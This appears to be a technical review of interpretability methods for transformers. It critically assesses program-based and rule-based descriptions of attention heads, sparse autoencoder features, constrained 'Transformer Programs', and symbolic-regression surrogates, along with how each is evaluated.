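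The remaining attention can be what makes the head useful. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with one head on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one followed fixed probabilities. After any of three trigger characters (t, e and the space), the next character copied the one before the trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the first token everywhere else. When they set the head's output to zero, predictions after ordinary characters were unaffected, but predictions after triggers became worse than random guessing. Replacing this head with the first-token program would stop it from copying, which is its only task, but the program would still get a high IoU on any text with few triggers.

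Whether a head is dormant can also depend on the kind of text. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 that is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code from GitHub. If Hayes and colleagues' pipeline were applied to a head like this, children's stories might show only its dormant behavior. Their later tests would not expose the mistake either, because none of the six question-answering benchmarks consists of code.

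The sink itself does not appear on every input. When Gu and colleagues repeated a single token 64 times, the share of LLaMA3-8B heads above their sink threshold fell from 99% to zero, because the model represents identical tokens identically and the first one no longer differs from the rest. The first-token program would still predict a sink for this input, and it would be wrong.

### Perplexity after replacement

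Hayes and colleagues tested whether the programs preserve what the network does by substituting them for attention heads in the running models, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. With a quarter of the heads replaced, they report an average perplexity increase as low as 16%. The test favors a small increase because it replaces the heads the programs fit best and uses text from TinyStories, which also supplied the patterns for writing the programs.

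Head-program pairs with a higher IoU tend to show a smaller increase in perplexity when the program replaces the head. This is some evidence that the score measures something the network uses. But heads that attend mostly to the first token have high scores, and removing them would raise perplexity only slightly, so they would produce the same correlation even if the programs captured none of their function.

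Deleting the same heads in the same order better separates the two possibilities. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had visibly different effects only after about a quarter of the heads were gone, when the programs did better. Up to that point, TinyLlama's programs therefore recovered a share of the loss that was roughly zero. Hayes and colleagues infer that the TinyLlama heads the programs fit best are mostly attention sinks that can be removed with little effect, and that the programs' advantage comes from the heads replaced later.

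Other studies of deletion make this plausible. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing heads that attend heavily to the first token hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, whereas the effects of removing other heads varied much more. When they removed such first-token heads in bulk, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%.

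Attention to the first token is an imperfect sign that a head can be removed. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models. They let the selection vary by input and measured how many heads they could zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. When they selected heads by attention to the first token, they could zero less than 5% on average. With the best other measure for each model, the average was 12%. For most models, that measure was the size of the head's output relative to other heads in its layer. A head can have a small output without attending mostly to the first token if it spreads its attention over several tokens with small value vectors.

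For Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that Hayes and colleagues used, the limit was about 8% of heads, and attention to the first token was the best measure. By this standard, the model has too few removable heads to explain why programs can replace a quarter of its heads with little damage. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and different measures of damage.

A program can also beat deletion without describing anything specific. Zeroing a head removes its average output as well as its response to the input, and later layers may rely on that average. Since the first token has little or no context, a program that always attends to it adds nearly the same vector at every position. That could restore part of the average and lower perplexity, much as mean ablation does less damage than zero ablation. Ruling this out would require comparing the programs with mean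 ablation, or with the first-token program in every head. If the more complicated programs still gave lower perplexity, their extra rules would be justified.

### Programs from the wrong category

For the second control, Hayes and colleagues had a language model sort the library into six categories, such as first-token and syntactic programs, and then replaced heads with random programs from the wrong categories. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced, which would take a model with a perplexity of 20 to over 220.

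So the choice of program does affect the network's performance. But outperforming wrong programs is a weak test, because they do far more damage than deleting the heads. Attention sinks may explain this. A head that normally attends to the first token adds almost nothing to the network's computation. If a wrong program makes it attend to verbs instead, it adds full-sized values that the rest of the network wasn't trained to handle. A program can do much better just by keeping the head's output small.

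The control also assumes that the categories differ. Hayes and colleagues test this by requiring the average attention patterns of any two categories to have an IoU below 0.4, and they note that all three models currently fail. Some "wrong" programs may therefore produce patterns much like the right ones. This similarity can't explain the damage, since near-correct programs should do less of it, but it means the experiment doesn't show that a head needs a program from its own category. It also weakens the maps in which Hayes and colleagues color each head by category, because heads in different colors may have similar patterns.

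### Question answering

Hayes and colleagues conclude from the question-answering results that their method can almost completely capture what up to 30–40% of heads do. But in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, deleting the heads worked about as well as replacing them with programs over all or most of that range. If a model answers equally well without a head, its answers can't show whether the program describes the head correctly.

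Multiple-choice accuracy also changes little when a model is damaged. Sok and colleagues found that, at a pruning ratio of 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6. The two measures also differ in GPT-2, where replacing heads with programs beats deleting them on perplexity from the start but not on the benchmarks.

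The tests are also small, with only 200 questions behind each accuracy, so a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about seven points. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after replacement reduces this uncertainty, but a loss of two or three points on one benchmark could easily go unnoticed. When programs from the wrong category replaced a quarter of the heads, accuracy fell close to guessing on most benchmarks. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, it was 28% on HellaSwag, which has four options per question, and 48% on PIQA, which has two. The benchmarks can therefore detect severe damage, but perhaps not the loss of a head's finer behavior.

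### Programs written for other heads

The fifth step, choosing each head's program from the whole library, changes almost every assignment. In GPT-2, the best program for 138 of the 144 heads (95.8%) was written for a different head. In TinyLlama, this was true of 703 of the 704 heads (99.9%). Assigning TinyLlama's programs at random would also give one head its own program, on average.

Near-copies in the library, which would make this harmless, can't be the whole explanation. In the table, switching from a head's own program to the best one raised the mean IoU by 0.15 in GPT-2 and by 0.39 in TinyLlama. For a TinyLlama head with average scores, the switch would raise the share of attention in the right place from 44% to 80%.

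Hayes and colleagues take the result to mean that some programs are general enough to fit many heads. That is reasonable, and it is useful for compression, since fewer than 1,000 programs cover the 1,520 heads in the three GPT-type models. The result is less encouraging for finding out what a particular head does. The language model wrote each program as a hypothesis about one head, based on data from that head. In TinyLlama, that hypothesis was usually poor, and the program that replaced it had been written for another head and was chosen only because its output overlapped more with this head's.

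The program that best matches a head can include rules that have nothing to do with that head. For example, a program might make verbs attend to their subjects and every other token attend to the first token. It could be the best match for a head that ignores grammar if its default rule fits well and the alternatives are worse. A reader of the code would then wrongly conclude that the head tracks subjects. Hayes and colleagues mention a related problem, which is that the programs' output sometimes contains structure that the real head lacks, such as a diagonal line of self-attention in the output for a BERT head.

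The choice between such labels often depends on small differences in score. In the three-token example, a program that gives 90% of the attention to the first token and 10% to the current one scores 0.94. If the 10% goes to the previous token instead, the score is 0.88. The programs describe different behavior, but most of each score comes from the default they share. Excluding that default, for instance by scoring only the attention to later tokens, would test the distinctive part of each program. Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors would come closer still to measuring what the head contributes.

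One can also test a program's rule directly. If the code has verbs attending to subjects, changing the subject's position should move the real head's attention. Without such a test, a high IoU is evidence only that the program summarizes where attention usually goes, and the program's comments and category name remain guesses.

### Heads that one text-based program may not fit

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, ran tests of this kind on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model. One early-layer head had three unrelated behaviors: it connected the two halves of years like 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776"; it connected the parts of long words; and it attended from each line break to an earlier one, which helps measure line width. When they tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head responded strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986. They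 had not noticed this limit in the examples, and a program based on a few dozen sentences would probably miss it too.

Another head, in the middle layers, responds to places that do not belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. A program would need a list of which cities are in which countries to predict this.

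The same head was much harder to read in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Some program could reproduce this pattern, since the model computes it from the text, but the program would also have to reproduce the earlier head's work, which can't be inferred from the word "a" alone.

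Such heads may be one reason why many scores remain below 0.6. Hayes and colleagues propose more rounds of revision and a more varied library. Their earlier project page shows how to combine several programs in a weighted sum. This could suit a head with three separate behaviors, though its label would then be a weighted list. Luger and colleagues doubt that the head is always the right unit to explain, and other researchers have written rules for smaller features inside heads.

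## Word-pattern rules for attention features in GPT-2

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes both which earlier words a head attends to and what those words add to its output. Replacing a head's attention pattern with a Python program, by contrast, leaves its values unexplained. The study covers all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and is separate from the one on bracket matching.

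Each rule applies to one feature of a head's output, not to the whole head. This suits heads that have several unrelated roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small do.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder approximates each internal vector $x$ as a weighted sum of fixed directions $d_j$:

$$x\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j\qquad f_j(x)=\sigma(\tilde d_j\cdot x)$$

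Each direction is called a feature, and $f_j(x)$ is its activation. The function $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero, and $\tilde d_j$ is a second learned vector that detects the feature. Training minimizes the approximation error plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero for any given input.

Friedman and colleagues took the features for each attention head's input from Joseph Bloom's published collection, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, which has 24,576 features for the residual stream at each layer. They trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on each head's output, using two billion tokens of web text.

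People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and guessing what the texts have in common. Friedman and colleagues object that this method is subjective and rarely reveals what switches the feature off.

### Two scores from the weights

Take an output feature that the vector $u$ detects. The head's output at position $t$ is a weighted average of values, so the feature's activation is $\sigma\bigl(u\cdot\sum_i A_{ti}W_Vx_i\bigr)$. Replacing each $x_i$ with its input features gives

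$$g_t\approx\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i\le t}A_{ti}\sum_k f_k(x_i)\,\mathrm{value}(k)\Bigr)\qquad \mathrm{value}(k)=u^{\top}W_Vd_k$$

The same substitution on the query and key side gives the score that determines $A_{ti}$ after the softmax:

$$S_{ti}\approx\sum_{q,k}f_q(x_t)\,f_k(x_i)\,\mathrm{attn}(q,k)\qquad \mathrm{attn}(q,k)=d_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_Kd_k$$

The value score measures how much input feature $k$ raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to a token with feature $k$. The attention score measures how strongly a current token with feature $q$ attends to a token with feature $k$. Both scores are computed by multiplying the features with the model's weights, so they are fixed, and only the activations depend on the text. The tables in decompiled RASP programs come from the same kind of multiplication, with symbols and positions in place of learned features.

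These formulas leave out the autoencoder's approximation error, its bias terms and layer normalization. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split attention scores the same way for single prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but keep the error and bias as separate terms.

### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

Friedman and colleagues illustrate their three types of rule with an output feature that promotes the word "English":

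- **Skip-gram rule**, `[Canadian city] ... speaks → English`. If a Canadian city came earlier and the current word is "speaks", the feature switches on. Both scores are positive.
- **Absence rule**, `[Montreal] ... speaks ↛ English`. "Montreal" attracts attention from "speaks" but has a negative value score, so it suppresses the feature. They call it a distractor.
- **Counting rule**, `#(Toronto or Vancouver ... speaks) > #(Montreal ... speaks)`. The feature switches on only if the first pattern occurs more often than the second.

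A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the second and third types arise. Suppose "speaks" gives "Toronto" an attention score of 3, "Montreal" a score of 4, and three other words a score of 0 each. The value scores are 2 for "Toronto", $-1$ for "Montreal" and 0 for the other words, and every activation is 1. With one "Toronto" and one "Montreal", the exponentials of the attention scores are 20.1, 54.6 and 1 for each of the other three words, which sum to 77.7.

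| Cities in the text | Attention on "Toronto" | Attention on "Montreal" | Sum before $\sigma$ | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 0.87 | none | 1.74 | on |
| Toronto, Montreal | 0.26 | 0.70 | −0.19 | off |
| Toronto twice, Montreal | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.26 | on |

"Montreal" takes attention from "Toronto", which cuts the positive contribution from 1.74 to 0.52, and subtracts another 0.70, so the feature turns off. A second "Toronto" turns it back on. The feature is on when $2e^3$ times the number of "Toronto"s exceeds $e^4$ times the number of "Montreal"s, which requires about 1.36 times as many "Toronto"s as "Montreal"s. Four "Toronto"s and three "Montreal"s would leave it off, so "occurs more often" is only an approximation unless the two patterns are equally strong.

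One feature in GPT-2's first layer responds to "then" when "If" appears earlier in the text. Describing another feature takes a longer list of rules, each pairing an earlier "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" with a current word such as "sober", "cruise" or "accelerate". Such a list predicts that the feature is active if any one of its rules applies.

A third feature fires on "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" appears. "Twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079), but its value score is only slightly negative ($-0.007$, against 0.119 for "://"). It therefore suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". With equal activations, "twitter" would need 17 times as much attention as "://" to cancel its contribution completely. A negative bias in the autoencoder could switch the feature off well before that, which is one reason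 the omitted bias terms matter.

The clearest example of counting is a first-layer feature for the word "games". In four of the texts that activate it most, the word appears four, three, two and two times, with activations of 0.79, 0.63, 0.58 and 0.51. Friedman and colleagues found only a few such features and did not estimate how common they are.

### Ranking the candidates

With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 604 million possible query-key pairs. Friedman and colleagues first take the 100 key features with the highest value scores. For each, they take the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs. They then rank the pairs in one of two ways.

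The weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores. For the "If" feature, the pair "If" and "then" gets $0.139\times0.132$, or 0.018. This ranking uses no text, so pairs that hardly ever occur can rank high. The top pairs for the same feature include one between "Both" and a query feature labeled "pos69", apparently for position 69. The test texts are only 64 tokens long, so this rule cannot apply to them.

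The gradient-based ranking avoids such pairs. It multiplies each pair's attention score by a dial $m_{q,k}$ set to 1, runs the head on sample texts and calculates how fast the output feature's activation changes as the dial turns:

$$\text{importance}(q,k)=\text{average of }\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial m_{q,k}}$$

A pair that never occurs in the sample has an importance of zero.

Both rankings start from key features with the highest value scores, so they exclude distractors. Friedman and colleagues then scored only skip-gram rules.

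### Precision and recall

The researchers sampled 100 output features per head, 14,400 in total. For each feature, they collected the 100 prefixes (texts up to a chosen token) with the highest activations and 100 random prefixes where the feature was inactive. They used half for ranking and half for testing. The appendix instead gives 150 of each, split three ways, but both versions leave about 100 prefixes per feature for testing.

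Precision is the share of the rules' "active" predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of active prefixes that the rules identify. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If the rules flag 40 of 50 active prefixes and 5 of 50 inactive ones, precision is $40/45=0.89$, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.84.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules, but its precision was lower. Features in later layers needed more rules and still had lower F1 scores.

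They do not define "well", and their curves show averages, not the share of features above a given score. On a balanced sample, a rule that always predicts "active" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so an average F1 somewhat above 0.67 would be a modest achievement. A list that never predicts "active" gets a precision of 1 by definition, which makes short lists look more precise than they are. Recall never falls as a list grows, because each new rule adds another way to predict "active".

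### Easy negatives and yes-or-no answers

Precision is much higher on a balanced sample than it would be on ordinary text, where most features are inactive most of the time. The rules in the example flag 80% of active prefixes and 10% of inactive ones. If the feature is active at 1% of positions, only about 7% of their "active" predictions would be right.

Random negatives are also easy to reject. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "years 2000 and 2001". A few random texts will almost never contain "2001", so they won't expose the error. They tested 300 explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, all of which had scored at least 0.8 on a test with five top-activating texts and five random ones. On sentences chosen to reveal both false positives and missed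 activations, the explanations' average precision was 0.64 and their average recall was 0.50. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a similar case, in which a feature fires on "stop" only in "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet an explanation covering every "stop" scores well.

Harder negatives also lower scores for autoencoder features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, had one language model describe features and another use the descriptions to predict where those features fire. For randomly chosen GPT-2 features, AUC was 0.753 with random negatives and 0.677 when the negatives were texts that activated a similar feature. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their own test favors recall over precision for this reason.

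A more demanding test is possible when the rule is simple. In a two-layer model, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* examines a feature that predicts "board" when a word that came before "board" appears again. The paper compares the feature with a program written to detect this pattern on a million tokens of text, and reports 68 places where the pattern was present but the feature was inactive. Often another word was more likely to come next, which is the kind of competition an absence rule should capture.

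Friedman and colleagues' measure also ignores the size of the activation. The rule `games ... games` would be right about all four texts in the counting example, even though it misses that the activation varies with the number of mentions. Friedman and colleagues mention that other researchers have instead used the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations. The size matters for a head's effect on the network because each feature contributes its direction to the output in proportion to its activation.

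### How common distractors are

To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took the strongest pair of key $k$ and query $q$ for each output feature. They checked whether there was a distractor, meaning another key with a higher attention score with $q$ and a negative value score. In the first layer, they found one for over a quarter of features according to the abstract, and over a third according to the introduction. The share rises with depth, and most features across the model have a distractor.

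This criterion is easy to meet by chance. If $k$ ranks fifth among the keys that attract $q$, and value scores are as likely to be negative as positive, at least one of the four keys above it will have a negative score 94% of the time. The negative score can also be tiny, as it is for "twitter".

Actual texts provide better evidence. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that match a skip-gram rule also contain its distractor, and the output feature is less active in those texts on average. For first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues also added the distractor word to the start of matching texts. The average activation fell, and it fell further with each extra copy. Any added word would take some attention, so comparing distractors with neutral words would show how much of the drop is specific to distractors.

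Precision and recall barely reflect this effect. The positive examples have the highest activations, so few of them are likely to contain an effective distractor, and random negatives rarely contain the skip-gram pattern. Skip-gram rules can therefore score well even on features where absence rules matter a lot. A fairer test would include texts with both the pattern and the distractor.

### Later layers

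In the first layer, input features correspond to tokens and positions, so one can read a rule as a pattern of words. In later layers, the input features come from earlier attention and feed-forward layers. Friedman and colleagues suggest replacing each of these features with the rules that produce it, which leads to longer patterns such as `[a] ... [b] ... [c] → d`. But they have no rules for the feed-forward layers, and ignoring those layers leaves the description incomplete.

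The missing feed-forward layers do not explain the lower F1 scores, because the test uses input feature activations from the running network, which already include those layers' effects. A version written entirely in words would probably do worse. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the input features may be poorly suited to describing later heads.

Another possible reason is that each rule uses only one pair of features, while the attention score adds up many. Kamath and colleagues found several pairs working in parallel when Claude completed "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", a name from earlier in the prompt. One pair linked "Mary" to the token after "Mary", and another linked features for names of aunts and uncles. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", when they removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the key side of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".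 Removing a feature gives stronger evidence of its role than a prediction score does, but only for one prompt at a time. Their method also cannot yet identify important distractors automatically.

The features used in the rules may be unreliable. Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 most important features in a GPT-2 autoencoder had no match in a second training run. However, all of the top 50 recurred when the autoencoder was trained with a penalty on the size of activations. Friedman and colleagues' input features come from autoencoders trained with a penalty of this kind, so the first result may not apply to them. A broader concern is that a feature can look meaningful without having been learned from the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability,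 against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Friedman and colleagues did not substitute their rules into GPT-2. That would require predicted activations for all of a head's features, which the yes-or-no rules do not supply. Even with perfect predictions, the autoencoder's errors would remain. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* replaced GPT-2 Small's attention outputs with autoencoder reconstructions, one layer at a time, and recovered 99% of the loss relative to zero-ablation in the first layer but only 76% to 90% in the others.

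A complete set of rules would also be very long. At 100 rules per feature, a head with 2,048 features needs about 200,000 rules, and the 144 heads together need about 29 million. A person can read the rules for one feature, but not the whole surrogate for one head.

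## Equations and code read from constrained or wrapped networks

The rule lists for GPT-2's heads are so long partly because nothing in its training favored a short description. One alternative is to constrain a transformer before training so that its weights can be converted into code. Another is to record the inputs and outputs of one component in an unmodified network and fit an equation to them.

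### Transformer Programs

The first approach began with *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). Friedman and colleagues gave each signal its own part of the residual stream, whereas signals overlap in an ordinary transformer. The vector at each position starts with two variables, the token and the position, and each component appends a new one.

A typical attention head selects one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table maps each query value to exactly one key value, for example position 5 to position 4. The head puts all its attention on the nearest match, or on the first token if there is none, and copies the value variable from there. Other heads count matches, and feed-forward layers are lookup tables with two inputs.

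These choices are all-or-nothing, but gradient descent requires quantities that can change gradually, so each choice is represented during training as a probability distribution over the options. Lowering the distribution's temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 concentrates nearly all the probability on one option. After training, Friedman and colleagues keep the most likely option for each choice and print the result as Python, with each table written as a series of `if` statements.

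The Python program computes exactly what the final network computes, so its match accuracy is 100% by construction. Only the network's performance on its task still has to be measured. On five of seven algorithmic tasks, with at most 8 or 16 tokens, more than 99% of output tokens were correct. The worst result was 75.7%, for listing symbols in order of frequency.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) points out that token accuracy can be high even when complete answers are wrong. On one of the seven tasks, token accuracy was 98.4%, but only 88% of the eight-token answers would be entirely correct if errors were independent. The paper also finds that accuracy can fall as training sharpens the soft choices into discrete ones. The program is an exact description only of the sharpened network, which may be less accurate than the network before sharpening.

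Exact code can also be hard to follow. The best programs for the seven tasks have 160 to 892 lines, even after automatic shortening. One sorting program sorts short strings by combining many rules of thumb, such as a head that attends to a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones.

Friedman and colleagues blame the training procedure more than the constraints. They wrote a two-layer program that reverses strings of any length, so the constraints allow a solution, but networks trained from random weights reached only about 24% token accuracy on strings of up to 16 tokens. When they set the attention tables and the choices of variables by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9%.

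On ordinary text, the constraints did little harm to performance at this small scale. In identifying names of people, places and organizations in news articles, the program had an F1 of 76.1, against 70.5 for a standard transformer. On four text classification tasks, it was at most three percentage points worse than the standard transformer. But on three of them, a classifier that ignores word order came within about one point of the program, so those tasks hardly test what attention adds.

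### Symbolic regression

A lookup table can list every input only if the variables have few possible values. A formula is the readable equivalent for a component that works with real numbers. Ordinary regression fits the coefficients of a formula with a fixed form, while symbolic regression also searches for the form.

The program PySR searches for formulas by imitating evolution. It keeps several populations of formulas, repeatedly draws a few at random and usually picks the fittest. It then changes part of a copy or swaps parts with another formula, and occasionally tunes the constants. A formula's complexity is normally the number of variables, constants and operations in it, so $x_1(x_2+3)$ has a complexity of five. PySR reports the most accurate formula it finds at each level of complexity, which gives a curve of complexity against error (the Pareto front).

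Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) print such a curve in *SymTorch* for a network that had learned how particles accelerate under an inverse-square force. The network is not a transformer, but the method is the same. They recorded one number that the network computes for each pair of particles. In the formulas, $m_2$ is the second particle's mass, $r$ is the distance between the particles, and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical components of their separation. The table leaves out overall scale factors and an added constant.

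| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $\Delta x/r^3$ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | $m_2\,\Delta x/r^3$ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | $m_2(\Delta x+\Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | $m_2(\Delta x+0.59\,\Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | $(m_2+0.06)(\Delta x+0.59\,\Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

To choose one formula, PySR computes how steeply the error falls for each unit of added complexity:

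$$\text{score}_j=-\frac{\ln(\text{error}_j/\text{error}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j-\text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

The fourth row scores $\ln(0.0260/0.0128)/2$, or 0.35, the highest on the curve. The chosen formula has the correct physical form, a mixture of the force's horizontal and vertical parts. The last row adds a constant that reduces the error by only 2%. However, the third row has twice the error of the fourth and scores almost as high, so a slightly different sample could have changed the choice.

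### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, combine a constrained architecture with symbolic regression. Their Discrete Transformer also keeps variables in separate slots, but each variable is a single real number. If $h$ is the list of variables at a position, a component reads its inputs $u$ through

$$u=S(W_{\text{read}},\tau)\,h$$

where $W_{\text{read}}$ contains learned scores for the variables, and $S$ turns each row of scores into weights that sum to one. As the temperature $\tau$ falls from 10 to 0.1 during training, each row of weights approaches a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the component reads specific variables.

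Attention heads work the same way. A head takes one number as its query and one as its key, expands both into vectors, and scores earlier positions by their dot products plus a learned preference for certain distances. It then applies $S$ to the scores. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, an ordinary softmax at temperature 10 gives weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. At temperature 0.1, the first weight is 0.99995. The head has no value matrix, so at the low temperature it copies one number unchanged. If the three positions contain 5, 7 and 9, its output is 6.9 at temperature 10 and 5.0 at temperature 0.1. Unlike the ordinary softmax in this example, $S$ also adds random noise and gradually switches to a function that can give weights of exactly zero.

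The feed-forward layer consists of several tiny networks. Each usually takes two variables and outputs one new number. The final prediction is a weighted sum of all the variables.

Zhang and colleagues then extract a program in three steps:

1. For each attention head, they test two hypotheses on validation data: that it copies from a fixed number of places back, or that it copies the largest or smallest of the last few values.
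2. For each tiny network, they record inputs and outputs and run PySR to find a formula.
3. They start from the final weighted sum, drop variables with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its pointer or formula until only the original inputs are left.

One network reads zeros and ones and reports whether the last two inputs differ. With clearer variable names and two identical pointers merged, its program is:

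```
previous = input one place back
v        = 3.57 * (previous - 0.41) * (current - 0.41) - 0.61
output   = -0.56 * v + 0.17 * current + 0.17 * previous
```

Multiplied out, this is very close to $x+y-2xy$, which is 1 if the two inputs $x$ and $y$ differ and 0 if they are equal.

### Results and exactness

The networks had one or two layers in most cases, and learned from a million sequences of ten numbers per task.

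| Type of task | Tasks | Programs with 100% accuracy | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic and mechanics | 8 | 6 | Binary division by 3 (67%), motion in a magnetic field (2%) |
| Nonlinear logic and arithmetic | 16 | 14 | Balanced brackets (98%), binary addition (99%) |
| Continuous quantities | 5 | Not applicable | Typical errors from 0.0000004 to 0.009 |

MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, got 21 of the 24 tasks in the first two rows fully right, one more than the Discrete Transformer. But it can't handle the continuous tasks, because it requires a finite set of internal states.

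The root-mean-square error that Zhang and colleagues report for their programs appears to measure distance from the correct answers, though they present it as a measure of how faithful the extraction is. For the magnetic task, the square of the program's error (10.6) and the network's mean squared error in training are both 112. For division by 3, both are 0.22. This suggests that the failures happened in training and carried over to the programs, but it does not show whether a program makes the same individual mistakes as its network.

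The extracted program is also less exact than a Transformer Program, because its formulas are fitted to recorded values. For example, the program for the logical operation AND divides by $y-0.52$, where $y$ is one of the two inputs. The formula gives the right answer for all four combinations of 0 and 1, but it goes to infinity at $y=0.52$, which a small feed-forward network cannot do. The formula therefore matches the network on the four inputs that occur but doesn't show how the network computes its answers.

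Some programs work only on sequences of the length used in training. The program for running totals adds the latest number in the sequence to the number nine places earlier. With ten inputs followed by their totals, that earlier number is the next input to add. With 20 inputs, the next input would be 19 places back.

The list of hypotheses for attention heads also limits the method. Some heads fit neither hypothesis, though Zhang and colleagues found that these heads did not affect the output. They had to add a new type of pointer for looking up a value by its key, and they kept ordinary soft attention for averaging all earlier numbers. Larger networks also produce repetitive code. A penalty on the output weights shortened three such programs from 78, 85 and 96 lines to 22, 42 and 34, with little loss of accuracy.

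### Equations in place of feed-forward layers

Tan and colleagues' SymTorch software works on networks not designed to be readable. It wraps a component, records its inputs and outputs on sample data, and uses PySR to fit a separate equation to each output. It can then replace the component with these equations in the running network.

They tried this on the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers. Each feed-forward layer takes in and puts out 1,536 numbers, far too many for symbolic regression. They therefore compressed the inputs to their 32 highest-variance directions and the outputs to 8, and fitted eight equations per layer to 6,000 samples from Wikipedia text. They started with the layers whose replacement did the least damage. The original model's perplexity was 10.8, and the table shows how much each change added to it.

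| Layers changed | Equations | Compression only | Layers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

When the results are converted to loss, the equations undo only 21% to 34% of the damage that deletion causes. As with the Python programs for attention heads, some of this improvement may come just from restoring the average output, which eight constants could do equally well.

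The third column shows results for the real feed-forward layer with its inputs and outputs compressed in the same way. Tan and colleagues conclude from it that compression causes most of the loss and the equations add little more. That holds for up to three layers, but with ten, the equations give far lower perplexity than the real layers under the same compression. The equations must therefore produce different outputs from the real layers on these inputs, so their lower perplexity is not evidence of fidelity.

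The results also depend on the choice of layers, and all ten are from the middle of the network. In the second layer, compression alone added 4.8 to the perplexity, while the equations added 1,982.

Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to make the model faster. Replacing seven layers made it 18.7% faster and saved 18.7% of its memory. By their own figures, the versions with one to four replaced layers offer the best trade-offs between speed and perplexity among similar models. They claim this for up to seven layers, but with five the model has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and is slower. The equations explain little, because their variables are compressed directions that nobody has interpreted.

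### Equations for a whole model's answers

SymTorch can also treat a whole model as one component. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert temperatures and count the ones in a six-digit string. For every task except counting, the correct formula was on the curve, but PySR's scoring rule chose a more complicated one. For multiplication, the choice was

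$$x_1\left(x_0+\frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\right)$$

They interpret the extra term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. However, the sine of a three-digit whole number jumps irregularly from one number to the next, so the term may only fit a few bad answers. Testing the equation on new pairs of numbers would help decide between these interpretations.

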